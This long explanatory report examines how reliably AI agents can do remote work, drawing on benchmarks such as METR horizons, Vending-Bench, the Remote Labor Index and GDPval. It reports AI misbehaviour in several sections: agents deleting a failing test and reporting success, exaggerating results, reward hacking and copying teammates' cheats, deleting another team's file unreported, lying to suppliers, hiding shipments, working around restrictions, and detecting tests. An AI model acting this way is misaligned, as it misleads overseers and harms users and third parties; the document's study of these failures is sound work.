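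METR's results lie in between. On tasks lasting from 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and got mixed results on the rest. Zhao cites an analysis in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous, whereas about 60% would have been if the runs were independent. He also cites a study of how much horizons shrink when an AI has to pass a task four times out of four. Ord's model, which assumes one failure rate for all tasks, implies that they would shrink by a factor of four. They actually shrank by a factor of about 2.4 on average, so the models were more consistent than one would expect from their average success rates.

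That is encouraging, but repeating an identical task is an easy test. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) separates reliability from average success and divides it into consistency across runs, robustness to small changes in conditions, predictability of failure, and severity of mistakes. Across 14 models, the study found that recent gains in ability had brought only small improvements in reliability. It dates from early 2026, so it doesn't cover current models, but its distinction still applies. An agent's 50% horizon could rise entirely because it occasionally manages new tasks, and people would still need to check its work on the old ones.

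### Employees fail too

A 99% standard may be more than employers get from people. METR's March note mentions research on human reliability that puts the failure rate on trivial tasks between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100. If an employee did one trivial task a minute, failed at the lower rate and could not recover from any failure, the chance of getting through a 40-hour week would be about six in a million. People do get through their weeks, because most slips do no lasting harm and they or their colleagues catch many of the others. Ord's formula counts only failures that make the whole task fail, so it poorly describes anyone who can repair mistakes.

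METR's human testers are an imperfect baseline for employees because they had no background in the project and could not ask a colleague. The blog emptysqua.re points out that they could fail by submitting a wrong answer, giving up or running out of time after eight hours, whereas the AIs could fail only in the first way. In an ordinary job, many of the human failures would have been late deliveries. METR bases the length of a task only on successful human attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for the failed ones raises the AIs' time horizons by 28–47%.

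The human success rate on a month's unsupervised work is unknown, and it must vary widely between jobs. If a competent contractor delivers an acceptable result on 85% of four-week projects, an AI would need a horizon of about 680 hours to match that under Ord's model, rather than the 11,000 hours needed for 99%. Much of the disagreement about how far off an autonomous worker is could come from people assuming different standards of reliability.

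Even a model as reliable as the average human wouldn't carry the same risk, because a company that replaces its staff with it is relying on many copies of one worker. Take ten bookkeepers who each have a 10% chance of misapplying a new tax rule. If they err independently, on average one will get it wrong, and the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. Ten copies of a model might all read the rule the same way, in which case the expected number of errors is still one, but there is a 10% chance that every client's accounts are wrong.

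Shared failures also make it less useful to have several copies do the same work and take the majority answer. If three workers are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time when they are copies that always agree. The copies' agreement also makes their wrong answers look reliable. METR's data suggest that repetition would help mainly on tasks where a model's results are mixed, and hardly at all on those it always fails. Some of those tasks are probably hard enough that people or other models might fail them too, so the data don't show how much more alike the copies' mistakes are than those of ten accountants trained at the same firm.

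A clear advantage of identical workers is that a company can correct them all at once. If somebody notices that a model misunderstands a bookkeeping rule, the company can correct every copy that afternoon, whereas correcting one human bookkeeper does nothing for the others.

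## Correcting mistakes, learning the job and asking for help

An employee who notices and fixes mistakes can afford to make quite a few of them, and so can an AI. Suppose each step of a project fails with probability e, and the worker notices and repairs a share r of those failures. Each step then does lasting damage with probability e(1 − r), and the chance of getting through n steps without any is:

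P = (1 − e(1 − r))^n

In a 200-step task with a 1% error rate per step, an AI that never repairs its errors succeeds about 13% of the time, while one that repairs nine in ten succeeds about 82% of the time.

| Error rate per step | No repair | Repairs 50% | Repairs 90% | Repairs 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 82% | 90% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 13% | 37% | 82% | 98% |
| 5% | Under 0.01% | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |

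In this formula, repairing nine mistakes in ten has the same effect as making a tenth as many. An AI that gets 5% of its steps wrong and repairs 99% of those mistakes does better than one that gets 1% wrong and repairs 90%. Repair also has a practical advantage, because developers can only train away the kinds of mistake they foresee, while a check that the accounts balance will also catch some that nobody expected.

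The result is the same whoever corrects the mistakes. But if a manager finds them, the 82% measures how well the assistant and manager perform together, whereas an autonomous worker has to find its own mistakes.

### What repair costs

The formula assumes that the AI never mistakes a correct step for an error. Suppose it wrongly suspects 5% of its correct steps. Over 200 steps, it would catch about two real mistakes and raise about ten false alarms. If 2% of the unnecessary repairs broke something, the success rate would fall from 82% to 67%. If looking into each suspicion took as long as ten ordinary steps, the project would also take nearly 60% longer.

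Some mistakes can't be undone, such as sending a customer the wrong email. If 5% of failures are beyond repair, even an AI that fixes all the others succeeds only 90% of the time. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a public collection of complaints about AI agents from Reward Hacking in the Wild, gives a rough idea of how serious real failures are. An AI classifier rated 3.4% of 3,607 user-reported incidents as irreversible or critical, and another 17.1% as having a real cost to recover from. Nobody verified the reports. People are also more likely to complain publicly about lost files than about a misspelt heading, so serious failures probably make up a smaller share of all mistakes.

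The formula also treats every failure as equally easy to notice, but the misunderstanding that causes a mistake often hides it too. A bookkeeper who thinks a customer's deposit is income will see nothing wrong when rereading the entry. An AI that rechecks its own work will probably catch slips much more often than misunderstandings.

### Noticing errors without a failing test

When a coding agent makes a mistake, the program often crashes or a test fails, and the agent tries again. Much office work provides no such signal, though models sometimes correct themselves without one. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes reading the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 and seeing them change course when an approach wasn't working.

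The evidence about finished work is less encouraging. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) describes agents on tasks where they had no score to improve step by step. They made critical errors, justified doing easier versions of the task and exaggerated what they had accomplished. An agent that has switched to an easier task may well check its work against that task and find nothing wrong.

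An agent may not fix a mistake even when it has a clear sign that something is wrong. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce, an organization that studies how AI systems behave. In around 2% of them, an agent severely misrepresented its success. One agent had to convert a set of tests to a new format and couldn't get one of them to pass. It mentioned in its reasoning that it had removed the test, but in its summary for the user it listed the tests as converted, with a green tick.

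This agent had noticed the problem, so better error detection would not have helped. To repair a failure, an AI must both notice it and fix it properly. An AI that noticed 95% of its failures and properly fixed 80% of those would repair 76% overall. With a 1% error rate per step, it would complete 200 steps with no unrepaired errors about 62% of the time.

Neither METR nor Zhang measured the repair rate directly. Zhang's 2% is a share of sessions, and most sessions contain many steps. To measure the rate, researchers would have to plant mistakes in an agent's half-finished work and count how many it found without tests or any hint that something was wrong.

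### A simulated year in business

Andon Labs, a company that tests AIs by having them run businesses, designed *Vending-Bench 2* to measure whether a model can stay coherent over a task much longer than a coding session. The model gets $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a simulated year. It has to find suppliers, order stock by email and deal with customers, and its score is the money it has at the end.

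Recent models can run a simulated vending business at a profit for a year. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports average final balances from September of $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra, $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol and $10,537 for Grok 4.7. The earlier Grok 4.3 had finished with $35, less than it started with. Running GPT-6 Sol for the year cost $104 in fees, compared with $810 for Astra, so the two earned nearly the same after fees.

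However, mistakes in running a vending machine are small and easy to notice. A bad order costs a few dollars, and a run of them soon shows up in the bank balance. A misread contract or a badly reasoned report doesn't produce that kind of outside signal.

The score also doesn't measure how the models made their money. Claude Opus 5.5 reduced the prices it had paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower amounts for months, though it had dealt with that distributor for about three weeks. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Both Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 refused customers refunds. In a real company, a manager who did these things would need close supervision, however good the profits were.

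Innocent mistakes were also common. Andon Labs says models "misremember prices all the time", so it counted a false price as a lie only if the true price was in the text available to the model or the model's reasoning showed that it had invented the number on purpose.

Some models also recognise that they are being tested. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details from the benchmark's paper. It treated a supplier's closure as a trap and suspected that its trading partners were fake. It ordered in small quantities, missed the wholesale discounts and came twelfth. Its suspicions were partly right, because the test does include dishonest suppliers, but its result is poor evidence of how it would manage a real shop.

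Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* avoids that problem by using real customers. AIs think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. In early December 2026, all 15 businesses listed had lost money, between $18 and $503 each. Ten had sold nothing, and the other five had made 12 sales between them. Most new businesses lose money at first, and the list includes no businesses started by people with the same budget, so it is too early to conclude much. Still, finding something that strangers will pay for is harder for these models than restocking a machine.

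### Learning on the job

Patel's main argument is that employees are useful because they build up context, study their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise, not because of their raw intelligence. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to build AI tools for his podcast to do jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips to post. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks. His human editors had also started out imperfect, but they had learned what he and his audience liked, while the models did not improve.

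He compared using a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without having practiced. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes become.

Patel did find that models learn within a session. When he rewrote a model's bad paragraphs, its suggestions for the next ones improved, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. Claude Code dealt with long sessions by condensing them into summaries. He thought these summaries would be fragile outside software, where less of the important information is text. Even in software, Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement that he and the model had worked hard on, because the summary had left out the reason for it.

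Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, suggested on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that learning on the job might not be necessary. They thought that even if AI research stalled, companies could collect enough data on each kind of white-collar task to automate it within five years. Patel thought less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear in that case. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he noted that AI companies were paying for practice environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argued that this is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI isn't imminent if they won't.

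That choice leaves out other possibilities. A company might train its models to use Excel because doing so is profitable now, even if it expected them to learn such skills on their own in two years. New employees also arrive with general training, and most of what they learn at work is specific to their employer. Pre-training could cover the general skills, leaving the model to learn only what is specific to the employer.

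An AI might be able to learn much of what is specific to an employer from written material. Aschenbrenner's answer to the onboarding problem was roughly to let the model read everything a new hire would. Notes work well for a bookkeeper, because "this client pays quarterly" is easy to write down and an AI can reread every note before every task. They are less useful to a video editor, because much of what a good editor knows is taste, which is harder to write down. Patel's objection is therefore much stronger for some remote jobs than for others.

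Notes can preserve bad habits too. In the vending trial, Grok 4.7 recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. An AI that carries lessons from one week to the next needs a person or another system to check what it has learned.

By late 2026, developers had built more of this kind of memory into products and tests. OpenAI's dots learn their owners' preferences from feedback. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), a model practises each of ten tasks five times with a simulated robot, keeping only the notes and code it has written. It then attempts each task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. This is close to Patel's saxophone lesson, except that the model writes its own notes and can also keep working code, which is much more precise than advice.

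None of this amounts to the learning Patel had in mind, where an AI editor would understand his channel as deeply after six months as a person would. He gave AI a 50% chance of learning that well in any white-collar job by 2032. Ren and Khoja, who expected a breakthrough by the end of 2028, set a somewhat lower standard, that a model should generally not repeat its mistakes after feedback on a task. Speed would matter too, because few people would have the patience to teach an editor that learned on the job but needed a thousand corrections where a person needs two.

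Patel is cautious about dates but expects enormous gains when the problem is solved, because copies of a model could pool what they learn. One AI would in effect learn every job at once. He also expects companies to release flawed early versions first, so the change should be visible before it fully arrives.

### Honest reporting

Managers don't check everything an employee does, so they rely on the employee to tell them what went wrong. If that report is inaccurate, they lose a second chance to fix the mistake. The agent that deleted a failing test did more damage with its inaccurate summary than with the deletion, because a user who knew about the deletion could have restored the test.

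Reward hacking is when an AI cheats to satisfy a check instead of doing the job properly. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all its capability evaluations. Most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

The security startup Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often each of 20 models cheats on ordinary tasks. It uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

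| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's Ukrainian news report on the tracker, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

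If an AI did twenty tasks a week, each as tempting to cheat on as Gray Swan's, GPT-6.2 Astra would have about a 15% chance of cheating at least once, and Claude Fable 5.2 about 57%. Most real tasks probably offer fewer opportunities to cheat, so these are likely overestimates. The differences between models are more informative. Google's three models range from 8% to 63%, so an employer can't judge an agent's honesty by the company that made it.

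These rates may not apply to agents working in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94% of them cheated too, and 34% still did when an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

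This is a problem for running a long project as a chain of agents that read one another's records. In the repair formula, failures are independent, but here one agent's bad example makes the next agent more likely to fail. Deleting the example afterwards may not be enough. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. A company that caught a cheat might do better to restart the work with copies that had never seen it.

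### Knowing when to stop and ask

Overeagerness is the most common complaint in Reward Hacking in the Wild's collection of incidents, 43% of which have that label. Companies have reported agents working around restrictions instead of stopping to ask. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions.

Asking too often is also a failure, because it hands the job back to the manager. A sensible rule is to ask when the expected harm from guessing outweighs the interruption. If a question about an odd payment takes five minutes of the head of accounting's time, and a wrong guess takes two hours to find and correct, the AI should ask whenever its chance of guessing wrong is above about 4% (5/120). It should ask at a much lower level of doubt if a wrong guess would send money abroad that the firm could never recover.

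The rule works only if the AI's confidence is accurate. An AI that is wrong 20% of the time but estimates its risk of error at 2% will not ask about the odd payment, and its manager will have no reason to check it.

In mid-2025, Douglas and Bricken predicted that by the end of 2026 a person could tell an AI to do their taxes. It would search their email and orders, chase missing invoices, decide which costs were business expenses, ask for approval on edge cases and file the return. Patel bet against them and gave even odds that an AI could do a small business's taxes by 2028. The weak results on the accounting tests of July 2026 favour his later date.

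## Tests of whether AI can replace a remote worker

Researchers have mostly used two methods to test how much remote work beyond accounting AI can do. Some give AI models professional tasks from many fields and compare the results with a person's work. Others study whether AI could replace their own organization's staff. Neither method puts an AI in an ordinary job for six months, so both leave out part of what a remote employee does.

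### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on work that people were paid to do. It contains 240 finished projects in 23 fields, most of them from freelancers on the website Upwork. The projects include product designs, floor plans, animated advertisements, sound effects and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours, and the average price was $633. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, runs the index with the data company Scale AI.

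An AI gets the project brief, the input files and a list of file formats that the evaluators can open. Nobody answers its questions or corrects its work along the way. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's, and a majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed five each. The six that Manus completed were fairly small jobs, worth a total of $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%.

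The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports much better results from July 2026, with 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The figure for Fable 5 was originally 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that only 218 of the 240 projects could be evaluated before the US government restricted access to the model. Thirty-five successes out of 218 is 16.1%, and 38 out of 240 is 15.8%, so Fable 5 probably succeeded at three of the remaining 22.

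Fable 5 was still first on the official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, on 23 July, with a score of 15.8%. The leaderboard gives no margin of error, but with 240 projects, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 21%. The score predates GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, so today's best models would probably do better.

Part of the increase came from better test conditions. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in their review for Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, that the first agents had only an hour for each project and little of the relevant software. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50 per project ($150 for Fable 5), up from $30 at launch. But the models clearly improved too. Claude Opus 4.5 already had a longer time limit and more software when it scored 3.75%,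 and GPT-5.5 had much the same conditions as Fable 5 in July but completed fewer than half as many projects.

Mazeika and colleagues also calculate "autoflation", which is how much cheaper the whole set of projects becomes if a client uses the cheapest acceptable option for each one:

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(human's cost, cost of the cheapest successful AI) / Σ human's cost

If every AI fails at a project, the client pays the human price. The formula leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of finding out which ones failed. Suppose a client has ten $200 projects, and an AI that costs $20 per attempt can do one of them. Autoflation is 9%, because the total falls from $2,000 to $1,820. But a client who doesn't know which project the AI can do has to pay for ten attempts ($200) and nine freelancers ($1,800), which comes to $2,000 before the cost of checking the work.

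At a 15.8% success rate, trying the AI first on a $200 project saves money only if an attempt costs less than about $32, but Fable 5 could spend up to $150. The automation rate is therefore a better measure of what AI can do than of what an employer would save by using it.

The projects also leave out a lot of remote work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involved dealing with the client, working in a team or waiting to see the result (such as improving a website's search ranking), so an AI could do every project well and still be a poor colleague. They also excluded work that evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a web browser, including back-end development (building the parts of a website that users don't see). Current models are good at much of that work, so the index probably understates what AI can do with software and overstates how well it would do in a job with many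 meetings.

Outsiders can't easily check the projects because only ten are public. Keeping the rest private stops developers from training models on the answers. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page labels the benchmark "Not enough info", meaning Epoch AI's reviewers have not reached a verdict on its quality.

### Why most projects fail

Mazeika and colleagues grouped the reasons evaluators wrote in about 400 evaluations of the 2025 agents. Of the agents' submissions, 45.6% were of poor quality, 35.7% had missing or cut-off parts, 17.6% had corrupt or unusable files, and 14.8% had inconsistencies between files. Some had more than one of these problems. The failures included a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes, childlike drawings made of simple shapes, and a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next.

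A competent freelancer would notice most of these problems before sending the work. Mazeika and colleagues attributed many failures to agents being unable to check their work and fix mistakes, especially in architecture, games and websites, where checking means inspecting and testing the result. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts.

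For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety added a critic, a second AI agent that reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would. The first agent then revised the work until the critic approved it or the money ran out. The Center found this useful because agents tended to overrate their own work. An employer could use the same arrangement without any people, so it counts as self-correction by the whole system.

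AI reviewers are still far too lenient to replace human ones. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it so that it passed about as much of the earlier models' work as people did (3.3%). It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for people, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. Even if the judge passed every good project, about two-thirds of the GPT-5.5 work it approved was below standard.

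GPT-5.5 was asked to redesign a bathroom for a client who wanted realistic pictures of the new room. It supplied an attractive picture that it had made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model of the room was crude and had no textures. A reviewer who opened the model in the right program would notice this at once, but current AI agents are still bad at using such programs, which makes it difficult for them to check this kind of work.

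Work that looks better takes more effort to judge. Fable 5's design for an engagement ring was much better than earlier models' attempts, but a close look at the prongs showed that it still wasn't professional. The human evaluators of the 2025 agents agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is close to what chance would produce when nearly all the work is bad. Two people who each rejected 97% of it at random would agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the AI's work became more complex.

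On the Remote Labor Index, AI's success rate stays flat or rises slightly as projects get longer, whereas METR's time horizons rely on tasks getting harder for AI as they take people longer. Models still can't do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but they take minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. An employer with a similar mix of work could better judge whether AI can do a project from what it involves than from how long it usually takes.

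### Tasks with clear instructions

OpenAI's GDPval came out at about the same time as the Remote Labor Index and seemed to show AI much closer to professional standards. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each of 44 occupations, all of which people can do on a computer. In one, an account manager for a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote from a spreadsheet of prices and some international standards. In another, a government employee answers an inquiry about a savings plan. Other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and choose the one they prefer, or call it a tie.

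At launch, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, evaluators preferred the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, in 47% of cases. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). That is an increase of 27 percentage points if the 47% included ties, and 13 if it didn't.

Brand and Burnham compared GDPval and the Remote Labor Index with a third test, APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor. APEX-Agents covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and its tasks are shorter but messier.

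| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 240 | 1,320 | 480 |
| Source of tasks | Real freelance projects | Written by experts | Written by experts |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Information supplied | Only what the task needs | Only what the task needs | Many irrelevant files as well |
| Web access | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who judges the work | Experts, against a person's work | Experts, against a person's work | An AI, against a list of criteria |
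| Best score in February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

In one APEX-Agents task, the AI must decide whether a data breach exposed personal data as European law defines it. The files mix the relevant law and details of the breach with documents about an unrelated client and privacy laws from other places. Finding the right material is a large part of many office jobs, and neither of the other tests measures it much. However, the task writers used AI models to help make the tasks harder, so APEX-Agents may be harder than ordinary work. The agents also had to manage 79 tools, many of them unnecessary, which may have lowered their scores.

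Windfall Trust attributes the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index partly to GDPval's instructions, which are more detailed than the freelancers' briefs in the Index. This is probably a minor factor, because Mazeika and colleagues checked that each brief and its files contained enough information to finish the project, and Brand and Burnham describe both tests as supplying everything relevant. The freelance projects take people about four times as long on average, but the July results suggest that length doesn't matter much either.

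The kind of output seems to matter more. GDPval mostly requires documents and spreadsheets, while the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects mostly require images, video, sound or 3D models. The 2025 agents' successes on the Remote Labor Index included report writing and other work similar to GDPval's tasks. For much of the rest, the agents also had poor tools, since programs such as Photoshop don't run on the test's Linux computers. GDPval is therefore more relevant to a company whose remote employees write reports, and the Remote Labor Index is more relevant to one whose employees design products.

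GDPval evaluators compare a model's work with a professional's, so a 74% score does not mean that 74% of the work was fit to use without checking. An evaluator might prefer a polished report that contains an expensive mistake, or reject a usable one because the professional's was better. Brand and Burnham could not tell how GDPval's organizers encouraged evaluators to think like paying customers rather than judge by appearance. About 5% of the tasks also assume a date that has since passed. One involves analysing the energy market for the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened.

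### What a perfect score would show

Brand and Burnham argue that even very high scores on all three tests would not show that AI could fully automate a profession. In the tests, the AI gets one set of instructions, works alone and hands in one set of results. In a real office, a manager often works out what they want by reacting to a draft, and a good employee takes account of company policies and plans that nobody mentioned. Brand and Burnham expect models that do better on the tests to be more useful, but mainly as assistants for separate tasks and less as substitutes for whole employees.

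They compare the likely effect with what coding agents have done to programming. People would do fewer tasks themselves and spend more time planning, delegating and checking results. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues similarly interpreted GDPval as evidence that AI could help professionals, but not that it could complete their projects from start to finish.

Mazeika and colleagues are more willing than Brand and Burnham to draw conclusions about jobs from success on projects. A calculator could replace people who did arithmetic for a living, but it couldn't do the jobs they took next. An AI that automated all current remote work, and hadn't simply learned the answers to a test, would probably have general skills that it could also use in new jobs. This argument is plausible for an AI that can do all remote work, but much weaker for one that has only completed 240 projects that exclude teamwork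 and clients. Mazeika and colleagues accept that an AI with a perfect score might still do worse than people at the work the projects leave out.

Low scores are easier to interpret than high ones. An agent that usually can't produce an acceptable floor plan isn't ready to replace a remote draughtsman, even if it communicates well in meetings. High scores would remove that objection, but an employer would still need to try the AI in the job.

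### Epoch AI's own jobs

In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho gave some of his regular tasks to the best AI agents. The agents failed every task, though Ho did not expect that to still be the case by 2030. Epoch AI presented the exercise as one others could repeat in their own jobs as models improve.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger version from October. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), it had 11 tasks and tested six models. The tasks included designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. Models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would, and Epoch AI judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff.

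The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues say they would still have rejected or sent back every piece of work if a person had submitted it. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that needed judgment. Fable 5.1 crammed too much information into a chart it had to design in Epoch AI's style, even though it had plenty of examples to follow.

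GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake while running a small experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't produce an answer, and it then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only the report might well believe it, because the runs really had failed. Catching the mistake would require checking how GPT-6 Astra had set up the experiment, which takes longer than reading the conclusions.

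Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Hong and colleagues removed that task from the test, and Epoch AI now partly automates it. This is sensible for the company but makes the average score misleading over time. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks as models become able to do them, the score could stay around 65% while AI takes over much of the work.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports another test, run in November. None of the six models met the standard for an employee, even though the two in the title had the highest scores on Epoch AI's general index of AI ability. Epoch AI is a small research organization with unusual work, so another employer might get quite different results. But the test is more recent than the published Remote Labor Index scores, and it suggests that the best models still needed somebody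 to review this kind of work.

### Anthropic's survey of its staff

AI companies also have reason to test AI on their own jobs because their safety policies depend on how much AI research a model can do. Anthropic once had a threshold for AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. In its February 2026 risk report, the company argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace such a researcher.

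METR reviewed that part of the report and found the evidence inadequate. It thought the survey provided little information about the level of risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were badly framed. METR's own research had found that people tend to give poorly calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

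The small sample alone leaves room for doubt. Even if all 16 people had answered no, and Anthropic had picked them at random, up to about 17% of its staff might have answered yes (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). With 15 answers the limit is 18%, so the miscounted answer has little effect on the result, though it is a sign of carelessness.

A bigger survey would narrow that range but could not show whether the employees were right. Few of them could have seen a new model spend several months attempting a junior researcher's job. They would mostly have used it as an assistant and corrected its mistakes, which gives them only a rough idea of how well it would do the job alone.

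METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could automate all of it. This omission turned out to be important, since METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. A survey that asks whether AI can replace a researcher could miss that change, because staff might truthfully keep answering no while their work went twice as fast.

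METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone, but more evidence had emerged since the model's release. METR's own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research in important fields without people, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating such a field. The tests are much better evidence than the lack of public reports, which is fairly weak support because a company that had automated its research might prefer to keep quiet.

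METR recommended a larger sample, different framing and more detailed answer options. It also wanted Anthropic to report other evidence that could give earlier warning. METR published an updated review alongside the original and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the update anticipated. METR tested Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 itself, so its conclusions about them rest partly on watching them attempt difficult work.

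### OpenAI's record of delegated tasks

OpenAI has measured how well its agents do on real tasks that researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises the November results. In October, agents working without human intervention completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For four- to eight-hour tasks, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%.

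Success fell less with task length than Ord's constant failure rate would predict, since under that assumption 46% success on the shorter tasks would imply about 21% on tasks twice as long. The type of work probably matters more, since success was 79% on monitoring training runs but 25% on writing the code that runs finished models for users.

Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the agents as failing 75% of the coding tasks. That is too pessimistic, because the 75% includes tasks that agents completed after a person stepped in. An employer who wants an assistant whose work is checked could still find those tasks worth handing over.

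The improvement since March is hard to interpret because, as OpenAI warned, researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If they learned which tasks agents do well and assigned more of them, the success rate would rise even if the models hadn't improved. For example, moving a fifth of the work from code for running models to monitoring would raise it by about 11 percentage points. If researchers instead gave agents harder tasks, the figures would understate the models' improvement.

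Researchers also used far more AI. The median researcher's daily use, at list prices, rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. Some of the increase came from more expensive models, so a company with a smaller budget might not get the same results.

OpenAI's method of identifying successes also raises some doubt. In its September analysis, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. The Center for AI Safety's experience with an AI judge is a reason for caution, although it is often easier to tell whether code works than whether a client would like a floor plan. If the uncertain outcomes were more often failures than successes, leaving them out would make the agents look better than they were.

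Even when an agent completed a task without intervention, researchers had chosen the problem and described it to the agent, and they still decided which results to pursue. The figures also lack a human comparison. A junior researcher would sometimes need help with the same four-hour tasks too, and unless we know how often, we can't say how far the agents fall short of an employee.

OpenAI found signs that agents were taking over part of its employees' jobs. Several teams held office hours where researchers could get help with faulty experiments. Attendance declined in 2026, and one team stopped its sessions to work on improving other systems. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical help. The employees who gave this help kept their jobs but spent less time on it.

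In November 2026, OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff, so the typical researcher would not have traded most of their colleagues for the agents. The question resembles the AI Futures Project's test for an Automated Coder, which is whether a company would rather lose its engineers than its AI, although a research team includes people who do more than write code.

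## Whether economic gains depend on full autonomy

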